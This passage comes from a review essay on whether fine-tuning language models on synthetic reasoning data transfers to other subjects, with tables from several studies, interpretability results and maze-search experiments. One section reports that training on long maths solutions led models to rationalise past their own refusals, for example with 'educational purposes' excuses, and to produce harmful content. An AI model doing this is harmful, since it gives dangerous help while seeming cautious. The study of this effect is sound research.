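Neither task tests transfer to another subject, because the model is still playing the same game or following the same kind of directions. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of transfer in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* They compared more than 20 open models and found that the RL-trained ones carried their mathematical gains into other tasks more often. Those models differed in many other ways, so the team also trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once with SFT and once with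 RL. For SFT, they used long solutions written by a larger Qwen model, keeping only those with correct answers. For RL, they used the same problems and rewarded correct answers.

| Average of four tests | Base model | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7% | 49.8% | 53.8% |
| Other reasoning (science, coding, planning, medicine) | 30.2% | 45.3% | 51.0% |
| Tasks that need little reasoning | 45.7% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

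The paper gives the RL model's average on other reasoning as 60.0%, but its four scores average 51.0%.

Nearly all of SFT's apparent gain in reasoning outside mathematics comes from ACPBench, a planning test, where the score rose from 10.7% to 68.6%. On the other three tests, the average went from 36.6% to 37.5% after SFT and to 46.2% after RL. The SFT model's coding score fell from 29.7% to 21.9%.

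Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain on the other tests}}{\text{average relative gain on the mathematics tests}}$$

The raw scores are a better guide than the relative gains or the index based on them. A relative gain is the change in a score divided by the base model's score, so tests with low starting scores dominate the average. The rise on ACPBench, for example, counts as a gain of 541%. The index also divides by the gain in mathematics, so a small gain there inflates it. A second SFT model, trained on the teacher's answers without its long thinking, improved only from 27.7% to 32.3% in mathematics, and its index for other reasoning was 741.5, about nine times the RL model's 79.6.

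The worst losses were on tasks that need little reasoning, and some of them seem to be failures to give a readable answer. HaluEval asks for a yes-or-no judgement on whether a statement is made up, so guessing should score about 50%, but the SFT model scored 2.3% and the base model 35.7%. SFT also changed the model's behaviour in ways that would bother a user. When asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the SFT model deliberated at length, repeatedly writing "Wait" and "Alternatively". Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 69.2% to 42.3%.

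### Scores that fall and then recover

In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier teams had stopped training too soon. They fine-tuned the same base model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on 20,480 mathematics problems with long solutions from Qwen3-32B that reached the correct answer. After one pass through the data, mathematics scores had risen sharply, but science and coding had improved little and instruction following had got worse, much as Huan's team had found.

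They then continued training to eight passes. On several tests outside mathematics, scores first fell and then climbed past the base model's. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the final score was 63.3%, up from 44.1%. The model's responses grew much longer at first and then shrank. Early in training, the model often repeated unsuccessful approaches. Later, it gave more correct answers in shorter responses, so the improvement can't have come simply from writing more.

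To find out whether the model needed more passes over the data or just more training, Ren and colleagues compared three schedules with 640 parameter updates each. In the two schedules shown in the middle columns of scores below, the model processed the same total of about 20,000 solutions, but in one it saw each solution once and in the other it saw an eighth as many solutions eight times each. The schedule in the last column used eight times as many solutions in each update.

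| Test | Base model | 20,480 solutions, once | About 2,500 solutions, eight times | 20,480 solutions, eight times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.7% | 48.0% | 61.7% | 66.0% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5% | 45.4% | 51.7% | 55.1% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 44.1% | 46.8% | 59.9% | 63.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 61.8% | 70.5% | 73.6% | 74.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2% | 59.8% | 63.4% | 68.9% |
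| HaluEval (spotting false statements) | 54.7% | 75.2% | 72.6% | 72.8% |

Repeating the training problems helped on every test here except HaluEval. On science questions, the model trained for a single pass scored less than three points above the base model, while the one trained for eight passes over far fewer problems scored almost 16 points above it. A researcher who tested only the single-pass model would have concluded that mathematics training barely transfers to science.

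Short training can't explain all of Huan's results, though. Ren's model scored 75.2% on HaluEval after a single pass, while Huan's scored 2.3% after training on similar solutions from the same teacher. This gap more likely comes from differences in how the two teams prompted the models or read their answers than from differences in what the models had learned.

Too much training can also lower scores. When Ren's team doubled the number of passes and the learning rate (the size of each update) and never lowered the rate, scores eventually fell in most subjects, including mathematics. Hosseini's team had found a similar decline much earlier in training, using short solutions to a narrow set of grade-school questions. Models seem to take longer both to learn long solutions to varied problems and to overfit them.

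The fall and recovery also appeared with DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher and in IBM's Granite model. Google's Gemma3-27B had a more erratic start but improved late in training. Transfer also occurred from coding to mathematics. After training on 20,000 coding solutions instead, the Qwen model scored 60.3% on the AIME, close to the 66.0% it reached by training on mathematics.

### What a number puzzle can teach

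If methods transfer between subjects, the training problems might not need much subject matter. Ren's team tested this with the number puzzle Countdown, whose long solutions are full of trial, error and checking but contain no science and only simple arithmetic. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B-Base after training on about 20,000 examples of each kind.

| Training data | MATH-500 | Coding | Science | Following instructions |
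|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Long mathematics solutions | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions, final write-up only | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
| Long Countdown solutions | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Short human solutions (NuminaMath) | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

Training on Countdown puzzles raised the science score by nine points, or about 18 questions. The model can't have learned any chemistry or physics from these puzzles, so it must have made better use of what it already knew. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning taught the model to search and check, since the base model may have already had those habits. Format alone is an unlikely explanation for the gain, because the mathematical write-ups also showed the model how to present a worked answer, yet they improved mathematics and science scores less than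 the puzzle solutions did.

The last row shows that SFT can also make a model worse in every subject. Ren's team blame the low quality of the NuminaMath solutions, some of which skip steps. But the write-ups came from a model related to the student, and earlier experiments found that student models often learn more from such text than from human solutions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of quality from that of style.

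Weaker models showed less transfer. InternLM2.5-20B has more parameters than the Qwen model, but its base version solved only 53.7% of MATH-500. Training on Countdown raised that score to 54.5% and its science score from 20.9% to 25.3%, about what guessing among four options would give. Training on long mathematics solutions helped much more, raising the scores to 80.3% on MATH-500 and 41.4% in science.

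Smaller Qwen3 models gained less from training on the long mathematics solutions. The 1.7B model improved little or got worse on every test, including mathematics, and kept writing very long responses after the larger models had become more concise. Ren and colleagues think small models copy the length of the solutions without learning the method. Size can't be the whole explanation, because Lippmann and Yang's 3B Llama model gained 32 points on MATH-500 from long traces. However, that model had already been through instruction tuning, and Lippmann and Yang did not test it in other subjects in the same way.

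### A loss of safety

Training on the long mathematics solutions also made models more likely to comply with harmful requests. Ren's team used HEx-PHI, a set of such requests, to test three base models before and during training, and GPT-4.1 judged the responses. The share of requests that produced seriously harmful content rose substantially in all three models. It rose much less when the team trained them on the final write-ups alone.

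Before training, the models often gave a short refusal. Afterwards, they tended to begin with a warning, give an excuse in their reasoning (such as that the information was "for educational purposes"), and then provide the information. An automatic search found such excuses in 6.3% of the base model's responses, 31.0% of responses after training on write-ups, and 67.3% after training on long solutions.

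Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist with a problem until it found a way through, and that it treated its own refusal as another obstacle. If so, the loss of safety is a case of transfer from mathematics. The comparison with write-ups supports this, because the write-ups and the long solutions covered the same problems and answers. But the long solutions also contained far more text, and that alone may have moved the model further from its original behaviour. Excuses and harmful responses rose together during training, with a correlation of 0.98, but two things that increase with training will correlate even if neither causes the other.

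### Giving SFT as many solutions as RL

The result of any comparison between SFT and RL depends on what the researchers hold equal. Ren's team also ran RL on their mathematics problems with the same number of updates as SFT, and SFT did better on all five reasoning tests. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, because the two methods used different amounts of compute and RL is sensitive to how the reward is set up.

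In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning (RL) and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually train a model on different amounts of text. In their RL runs, the model wrote eight solutions to each of about 17,000 mathematics problems, while a typical SFT set has one per problem. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with both methods and tested it on 12 tasks outside mathematics. The SFT solutions came either from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model, or from the copy of Qwen2.5-7B they had already trained with RL.

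| Training | Average of 12 tasks, one solution per problem | Average of 12 tasks, eight per problem |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions | 34.9% | 36.7% |
| SFT on the RL-trained model's solutions | 38.7% | 43.7% |
| SFT on the best mixture of the two | 40.1% | 44.4% |

The base model averaged 33.8% and the RL model 43.8%. SFT on eight solutions per problem, with the same proportion of wrong solutions as in RL, matched RL but did not clearly beat it. The best mixture was 0.6 points ahead, which is about one standard error, and each model was trained only once. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture scored 42.6% and RL 42.5%.

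A more serious objection is that 90% of the solutions in the best large mixture came from the RL-trained model. The experiment therefore shows that SFT can pass on what RL has already found, but not that SFT could have found it. With solutions from the independent teacher alone, SFT recovered only about three of the ten points that RL had gained. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the same recipe came closer, at 39.7%.

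Answer format probably also affects the averages. MMLU-Pro is a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10%. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B solution per problem, the model scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro and 0.8% on a related test, MMLU-Pro+, probably because the grading program couldn't read most of its answers. The base model's 9.2% on MMLU-Pro may have the same cause, in which case RL's jump to 45.7% partly reflects learning to answer in the expected form.

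These two tests account for most of the gap between the methods. Without them, the one-solution averages are 44.7% for RL, 41.7% for SFT on Qwen3-14B's solutions and 44.5% for the best mixture. SFT's deficit against RL shrinks from nine points to three, which weakens the original claim that SFT fails to generalise. The evidence that more solutions improved SFT's reasoning is also weaker, because some of the improvement could be better formatting.

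Hou and colleagues also checked whether the larger sets helped only by giving the model more training. They repeated smaller sets until the amount of training was about equal, and the models did worse outside mathematics than with the full set. This seems to contradict Ren's finding that repetition beats variety, but Ren's matched runs processed only about 20,000 solutions, compared with about 138,000 in Hou's. A model may need a certain amount of training before it can use long solutions at all, after which new solutions help more than repeated ones. Ren's results fit this explanation too, since eight passes over 20,480 solutions beat eight passes over 2,500, but nobody has tested it directly.

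RL also chooses its training problems in a way that ordinary SFT doesn't. In the version that Hou's team used, the model learns from each solution in proportion to its advantage within a group of solutions to the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here *r<sub>i</sub>* is the reward for solution *i*, 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If two of eight solutions are right, each right one has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from that problem. RL therefore concentrates on problems that the model solves some of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) attributes part of RL's advantage in vision-language models to this filtering. Similarly, Hou's team found that a text model improved more outside mathematics when they limited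 SFT to about 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL, even though the training set was smaller.

### Why the card players failed

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* attributes the collapse in Chu's experiments to training prompts that never vary, which a model can learn to ignore. The team tested this on Chu's card game and on Sokoban, where the model normally answers "up", "down", "left" or "right". They renamed these commands in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained on bare answers, scored 90% when the grader accepted only the old names and 0% when it accepted only the new ones. The model could still solve the puzzles, but it ignored the new names.

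The team then varied the rules in the training prompts, added written steps to the solutions, or did both. The table gives success rates for the Llama model.

| Training | Sokoban, commands renamed as letters | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Card game, Chu's new values | Card game, five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answers | 0% | 8% | 0% | 1% |
| Bare answers, varied prompts | 89% | 12% | 6% | 0% |
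| Written steps | 32% | 24% | 86% | 18% |
| Written steps, varied prompts | 95% | 30% | 89% | 23% |
| RL | 18% | 2% | 76% | 37% |

Varied prompts fixed the problem with renamed commands, as the explanation predicts. But on the rule change that Chu's team had tested, they raised success only to 6%, while written steps without varied prompts raised it to 86%. The new card values include numbers above 10, which never appear in the ordinary training problems, so the model has to do unfamiliar arithmetic as well as read the rule. Writing out the card values and trying combinations probably helps with both.

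The comparison with RL makes SFT look better than it should. The RL version solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles, so it was a weak baseline on that task. The team also picked each model's best checkpoint by its average score on the tests themselves. The written steps came from a Qwen3-8B model that the team had first trained with RL on each game, so here, too, SFT was copying the results of RL.

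### Fictional families and real questions

*Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Kabra, Yin and colleagues, 2026) avoided this difficulty by using solutions written by a program. The paper studied multi-hop questions, which require the reader to combine facts from several places. In one of its synthetic sets, the model reads 25 invented biographies and has to find, for example, the nephew of a birdwatcher's friend. The other sets consist of arithmetic word problems, family trees, and knights-and-knaves puzzles. None of the sets contains facts that would help answer a question about the real world.

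RL on 10,000 problems from any of the four sets improved small models on real multi-hop questions based on Wikipedia. The arithmetic set also came with worked solutions, so the team used it to compare RL with SFT. The real questions in this comparison came from HotpotQA, which supplies the relevant passages and gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the correct one.

| Model and training | New arithmetic problems | HotpotQA |
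|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, before | 2.4% | 35.7 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, SFT | 77.4% | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, RL | 64.5% | 47.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, before | 13.5% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, SFT | 77.4% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, RL | 85.3% | 66.6 |

SFT taught the smaller model more arithmetic than RL did, yet RL helped it much more on the real questions. Kabra and colleagues conclude that SFT did not teach the skill of combining facts. The smaller model did gain four points from SFT, but each score has a standard error of about two points, so the gain could be due to chance.

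RL could also have helped by teaching the models to format their answers correctly, so the team trained copies with a reward for format alone. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 2 to 43 on HotpotQA. It raised Qwen3-0.6B by only two points, so most of that model's 12-point gain from RL on arithmetic must have another source. The evidence is less clear for Qwen3-1.7B. Format training raised its score from 59 to 64, most of the way to the 67 it reached with RL on arithmetic, although the team say that format explains none of its gain.

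The models' written steps are better evidence. For some of the real questions, the correct intermediate answers are known, and these appeared more and more often in the 0.6B model's responses as RL continued, even though the reward depended only on the final answer to a synthetic problem.

The SFT result applies to a narrow case. The training solutions followed a program's fixed templates, and the models had 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters. Ren's team found little transfer in models in that size range, even when the training data were long solutions by a strong teacher. The Qwen3 models had also already learned to reason at length. SFT on terse arithmetic solutions may have replaced that reasoning with a worse style, while RL let the models keep their own way of writing.

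### Conditions for transfer

The teams disagree about whether RL is inherently better, but their results consistently show that SFT needs training solutions that include the work of finding an answer. Transfer was poor or absent with bare answers, program-written templates and short human solutions. The clearest gains came from long solutions that include the search for an answer. It also helps if a solution resembles what the student model would write. In Hou's experiment, the student learned more from a trained copy of itself than from a stronger model.

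The training data must vary in the same ways as the test, in methods as well as instructions. Hou's team had a model label the methods in their mathematics solutions, and it found 138. Sets with one solution per problem covered 101 of these methods well, and sets with eight covered 132. When the team left out solutions that used the rarer methods, the student model used those methods on MMLU-Pro 455 times instead of 550, and reached the right answer with them 40 times instead of 108. These counts don't show how much the student model's overall accuracy changed.

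Finally, the student must be capable enough at the start, for RL as well as SFT. Chu's model learned nothing from RL without some SFT first, because its rambling responses never earned a reward. The Sokoban models also needed a few steps of SFT before RL could begin. But when Chu's team started with a model that had been through too much SFT, RL could not restore its ability to follow a new rule.

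## What does fine-tuning change inside the model?

Most of the evidence so far comes from what models write. Two models can score the same on a test while computing their answers differently, and the difference may matter only on problems the test leaves out. Researchers have therefore looked inside the network for the effects of training.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, found that language models learned two different methods for the same task. They trained or fine-tuned models to predict the final order of a few objects after a sequence of rearrangements. Some models merged neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then merged the pairs into fours, and so on through successive layers. Others first worked out whether the whole sequence amounted to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out 60 of the 120 possible orders of five objects, and then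 found the right order by merging. The second method seems hard for a network to carry out reliably, and the choice of method sometimes made a large difference on long sequences. Chance largely determined which method a model learned, although a preliminary training task could influence it.

The team told the two methods apart with probes, like those Ye's team used on the iGSM models, and with activation patching. In patching, which Lin's team also used, researchers copy some activations from a run on one problem into a run on a slightly different one and see whether the answer changes. Unlike probing, patching tests whether the network uses the information it contains.

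Patching can also give misleading results. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) shows that patching one place at a time can miss effects that depend on several places together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking that patching some components restores a behaviour, that removing them destroys it, and that the effect holds on new examples. Few studies of fine-tuning make all three checks.

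### An existing circuit, strengthened

A circuit is a set of components that together cause a particular behaviour. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) looked for the circuit that Llama-7B uses to track where objects are. Each prompt describes seven objects in seven boxes, as in "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q", and ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple".

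Two of the fine-tuned versions they studied, Goat-7B and FLoat-7B, had trained on program-generated arithmetic. Neither had trained on boxes, but both did much better than the original model. To find out why, the team searched for the attention heads involved. An attention head is a unit that copies information from some tokens to others. The team replaced the signals passing between pairs of components, working backwards from the answer, and dropped any head that contributed little. This left a circuit of 72 heads. They then tested the same 72 heads in each model, replacing each remaining head's output with its average.

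| Model | Fine-tuning data | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with only the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | None | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, using LoRA | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all parameters | 82% | 72% |

Random sets with the same number of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore survived fine-tuning and accounted for most of the new models' accuracy. When the team searched for circuits from scratch in the two arithmetic models, they found larger circuits of 175 heads, which included nearly all of the original heads.

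The extra heads did the same jobs as the old ones. In every model, the circuit worked mainly by passing along the position of the right object. Suppose one prompt asks about the third object in its list, and another asks about the first object in a different list. When the team copied the position-carrying activations from the first prompt into the second, the model tended to name the third object in the second list. The team also took the outputs of the heads that fetch the object in an arithmetic model and copied them into Llama-7B, which was enough to raise Llama's accuracy to the arithmetic model's level.

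This is good evidence that fine-tuning on synthetic data can strengthen a procedure a model already has. But the team examined a side effect of the training, not arithmetic itself, so they could have missed any new procedure or shortcut the models learned for arithmetic. The objects also never moved between boxes, which makes the task closer to lookup than to multi-step reasoning.

### New attention heads after mathematics training

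For mathematics, by contrast, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that training turns attention heads that hardly mattered into ones critical to reasoning. Their main baseline was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. They trained one copy with SFT on the long solutions in OpenR1-Math-220k and others with RL.

To find each model's circuit, the researchers compared prompts that began the answer in different styles. One opening came from a fine-tuned model, such as "Okay, so I have this problem", and the other came from the baseline, such as "To determine the". A program estimated how much each connection in the network contributed to the difference in output, and the researchers kept the connections that contributed most. They counted an attention head as new if it appeared in the fine-tuned model's circuit but not in the baseline's.

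The baseline's circuit had 56 heads. SFT added 34, and RL added 19 or 20, depending on the training problems. A similar model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's solutions had 32 new heads. During SFT, about half of the new heads appeared in the first 100 steps, and most of them stayed. During RL, heads joined and left the circuit as the reward rose and fell.

The team then tested the DeepSeek models by ablation. They disabled about five to ten heads at a time, by setting their output to zero, to see what happened.

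| Model | Heads removed | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA (science) | AMC (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0% | 26.6% | 18.6% | 66.2% |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6% | 16.6% | 17.1% | 59.0% |
| 1.5B | Heads found only in the baseline | 30.0% | 23.3% | 12.1% | 53.0% |
| 1.5B | Heads used for trivia questions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 7B | None | 40.0% | 43.3% | 35.3% | 81.9% |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3% | 46.6% | 35.8% | 78.3% |

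These results don't show that the new heads are critical. Removing them lowered every score in the smaller model, but the drop on the 2024 AIME amounts to one problem, and removing the baseline's heads did more damage on two of the four tests. In the larger model, three scores went up. The collapse after removing the trivia heads also shows that removing heads with no special connection to mathematics can destroy a model's mathematical ability.

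Removing the SFT heads had a much larger effect, cutting the AIME score from 13.3% to zero and the MATH score from 56.0% to 0.1%. However, the AIME and AMC scores before removal match the baseline's, so the team seems to have removed the heads from the baseline rather than the fine-tuned model. If so, the heads were already essential before SFT, which contradicts the claim that they had been negligible.

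Changing the strength of the heads gave equally puzzling results. When Park and colleagues amplified a group of RL heads in the baseline by 30%, its MATH score rose from 56.0% to 60.2%, but halving the same heads' output raised the score more, to 63.0%. AIME accuracy fell to 3.3% in both cases. They also ran a small trial of a gentler ablation, replacing a head's output with its average instead of zero. Ablating either new heads or baseline heads this way lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%, so ablating the new heads no longer had a distinct effect.

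The new heads may have more to do with style than with mathematics. The prompts used to find them differed in how an answer begins, so the search would pick up any head that helps a model continue in the conversational style of its training solutions. SFT did change the model's style, but the fine-tuned model got more problems newly wrong than newly right, often because it overcomplicated its solutions. On one AIME problem, it reached the correct answer, 540, then wrote "But wait, hold on" and finished with 286.

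A model's circuit can change a great deal with little change in what the model can do. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained eight models to perform the same behaviours through fewer connections, rewarding them for matching their original outputs and requiring them to keep nearly all of their accuracy. In 30 of 32 cases, the resulting circuit was smaller than the best one that a standard search found in the original model, by a factor of eight on average. Senthil Kumar also notes that different search methods and data can produce different circuits for the same model, so some of the heads that appear to be new may only reflect how the search was done.

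### Training only the components that help

If a small circuit causes correct reasoning, strengthening that circuit alone should improve a model. *Constructive Circuit Amplification* (Prakash, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested this on instruction-tuned models using GSM-Symbolic, a set of program-generated variants of grade-school math problems.

Researchers began by finding the word at which a solution goes wrong. For each problem, they collected a correct and an incorrect solution from the same model. They then had the model complete longer and longer beginnings of one solution until one additional word changed the final answer from right to wrong or the reverse. In one wrong solution, the model had worked out that a grade had 38 girls and 29 boys and noted that six girls were absent. It then wrote "but no", when "but the" would have led to the right answer.

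Next, the team searched for the attention heads and individual neurons that made the better word more likely when their outputs were doubled. Finally, they trained only those components to prefer the better word. For comparison, they also ran the same training on every component and, separately, ran ordinary LoRA fine-tuning.

| Model | Before | Only selected components | Any component | Ordinary LoRA |
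|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% | 80.6% | 74.6% |

The selected components made up between 0.17% and 1.59% of each model, and training them barely affected its scores on tests of general knowledge. But letting every component change worked about as well and did little more harm elsewhere, so the experiment shows that changing a few components is enough, not that the ability resides in them. Peng's team likewise showed only that changing the MLP layers was enough for training on theorems. Choosing the right word to correct seems to have mattered more than limiting which components could change. All four models improved less when the team used a simpler rule that picked the first word where the two solutions differed.

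The test can't show whether the models learned a better method or a better shortcut. The training problems came from the templates on which each model had scored below 80%, and the test included those templates with new names and numbers. A rule that worked only for those templates would also have raised the score.

### Do the changed features concern reasoning?

Heads and neurons are hard to interpret because a single one often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to separate them. It learns a large dictionary of patterns, called features, and represents each of the model's activations as a combination of a few features. Researchers then label a feature by looking at the text that activates it.

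Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, studied Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already instruction-tuned. Chopra ran further SFT on it with 2,000 GSM8K problems and their human-written solutions, then compared its activations before and after. Chopra also compared the features that Google's published autoencoders extracted from those activations. Both comparisons used cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in exactly the same direction. In layer 22 of 26, the similarity was 0.968 for the raw activations but only 0.708 for the features. In layer 7, the figures were 0.996 and 0.894.

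Chopra takes this as a sign that small changes in the activations hide large changes in meaning. That may be true, but a feature switches on only when its signal passes a threshold, so a small change can turn it on or off. Without a comparison with random changes of the same size, it is hard to tell how much of the drop reflects learning. Also, the autoencoder was trained on the original model, so it may describe the fine-tuned one less accurately.

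An AI judge then sorted the most affected features by their descriptions. Of the 20 it sorted in layer 22, five concerned computer code, four concerned the structure of text, and three concerned reasoning. Code was also the largest group after SFT on MultiNLI, the sentence-pair collection, although neither task involves programming. The study doesn't report whether the model became better at mathematics, so none of these changes can be linked to an improvement.

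The "reasoning" label is also doubtful. The judge's instructions defined reasoning partly by words such as "because" and "therefore", which a model can use without reasoning. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) develops a test for this problem and applies it to six models with 2 to 12 billion parameters.

They first chose the 100 features in each setting that best distinguished worked solutions from ordinary web text, which is how earlier researchers had usually found reasoning features. They then tried to prove each one wrong in two stages:

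1. They inserted a few of the words that most strongly activated the feature into ordinary web text. A feature that tracks reasoning should not respond.
2. If it passed, they had Gemini 3 Pro guess what the feature was detecting and write counterexamples. Some were texts without reasoning that should activate the feature anyway, and others were paraphrases of real reasoning that should not activate it.

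In the first stage, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words, though some only weakly. The researchers tested 248 of the remaining features in the second stage, and none passed. Many responded to phrases like "Let's break down" or "The problem asks", whether or not any reasoning followed.

Ma's team also explain why autoencoders might favour such features. Training penalises an autoencoder for every feature it uses. In their simplified model, this penalty shrinks each signal by a fixed amount and removes any signal smaller than that. If the amount is 0.2, a signal of 1 that a word like "wait" produces in a single direction shrinks to 0.8. If the content of the reasoning is just as strong overall but varies across 100 directions, the typical signal in each direction is only 0.1, and the penalty removes about 95% of these signals.

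The test is very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find exceptions, so even a useful feature might fail. The test would be more convincing if a feature known to track meaning passed it. Ma and colleagues also examined features one at a time, and they acknowledge that reasoning could be distributed across many. Their results therefore show that the usual way of finding reasoning features doesn't identify an internal reasoning process, not that the models lack one.

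This matters especially for SFT, because training on worked solutions changes a model's vocabulary whatever else it does. For example, the Qwen student trained on shuffled traces began using words like "Wait" but showed little of the gain in accuracy. A feature that responds to such words would have been more active in that student despite the small gain.

### Procedures and shortcuts found so far

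Researchers have found that synthetic data can teach both a procedure and a shortcut, but in small models trained from scratch, like those of Lin and colleagues. To check that the network trained on steps in a fixed order really calculated one step at a time, Lin's team changed *a* = 4 + 6 and *d* = *a* + 5 to *a* = 4 + 1 and *d* = *a* + 10, which leaves *d* at 15. Patching in activations from the changed problem affected the answer when they came from the first two steps, but much less when they came from later ones, as one would expect if the network passes on only the value of *d*. The network also completely lost its ability to solve the problems when the team stopped each token from using information outside its own step, and recovered quickly when they restored access to the previous step.

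The rearrangement models give more direct evidence about fine-tuning, since some of them were trained on ordinary language first. They use a merging method that is a general procedure for the rearrangement task, and their data came from a program. But Li and colleagues note that fine-tuning can reuse circuits from earlier training, so training on this data may have adapted an existing mechanism instead of creating a new one.

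No study has yet done the same for SFT on teacher-written mathematics. In the clearest result, from the box-tracking task, training on synthetic arithmetic strengthened a procedure the model already had. The evidence for new reasoning heads is too inconsistent to show that SFT created a procedure, and none of the studies has traced a wrong answer to a shortcut that SFT created. To look for one, researchers could plant a known shortcut in a synthetic training set, as Shuieh's team did, and then use patching to find the components that implement it.

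## Do the written steps have to be correct for the answer to be correct?

Training the iGSM models on steps copied from other problems worked no better than training them on answers alone. On maze problems, however, such steps worked about as well as correct ones. The researchers who found this now argue against calling a model's written steps "thinking".

### Mazes and the A* algorithm

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch to find paths through 30-by-30 mazes. The models used the Qwen2.5-0.5B architecture with a much smaller vocabulary, which cut their size from 500 million parameters to about 380 million. Each training example contained a maze, a trace of the search for a path, and the path itself.

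The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps an open list of cells to explore and scores each one as the number of steps from the start plus an estimate of the number left to the goal. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest score and adds that cell's free neighbours to the list. When it closes the goal, it traces the route back to the start. This route is the shortest path if the estimate meets certain conditions.

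The estimate in these experiments ignores walls and adds the horizontal and vertical distances to the goal. The score of a cell *n* is therefore:

$$f(n) = g(n) + |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|$$

Here *g*(*n*) is the number of steps from the start. If the start is at (1, 3) and the goal is at (2, 5), the start's score is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3, and the trace records closing it as "close 1 3 c0 c3".

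A program checks a model's trace by replaying it line by line. It rejects the trace if the model opens a wall, closes a cell that is not on the open list, or stops before closing the goal. It also rejects a trace that leads to a different path from the one the model then writes. The path counts as correct if it is legal and reaches the goal, even if a shorter one exists.

### Right paths after invalid traces

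The two main models each trained on 500,000 mazes, one only on mazes without loops and the other on mazes with randomly placed walls. On new mazes of the kind each had trained on, the first model found a correct path 79.9% of the time, and 2.3% of those paths followed an invalid trace. The second found a correct path 56.2% of the time, and 18.9% of those paths followed an invalid trace.

Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that trace validity and correct answers are only loosely connected, but their error counts suggest a close connection. Across five kinds of maze, only about 3% of the first model's invalid traces and 10% of the second's were followed by a correct path. This pattern would be expected if the models based their paths on their traces, although difficult mazes could also cause errors in both.

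The connection weakened on longer searches. The team trained another model on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, the model found 67.8% of the paths, and 12% of the correct paths came after an invalid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found 16.2%, and 48% of the correct paths came after an invalid trace. As problems got longer, the iGSM models' traces became less reliable in the same way.

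### Traces from the wrong maze

The team then shuffled the traces among the training mazes, so that each maze kept its own correct path but was paired with the search trace from a different maze. The table shows how often each model found a path. "Caves" are mazes with open chambers and loops.

| Training mazes | Test mazes | Trained on paths only | Correct traces | Swapped traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
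| No loops | Same kind | 10.0% | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| No loops | No loops, long corridors | 0.0% | 54.0% | 52.6% |
| No loops | Caves | 0.1% | 0.0% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Same kind | Not reported | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Random walls | No loops | Not reported | 40.8% | 45.8% |
| Random walls | Caves | Not reported | 62.1% | 95.4% |

The swapped traces contained nothing about the maze they were paired with, and the models trained on them never wrote a valid trace. Training on them still raised accuracy on loopless mazes from 10% to 83%. In the random-wall experiments, models trained on swapped traces also did much better than models trained on correct ones, and a second training run gave a similar result. Without a model trained on random-wall paths alone, it is unclear whether the swapped traces helped in those experiments or the correct ones hurt.

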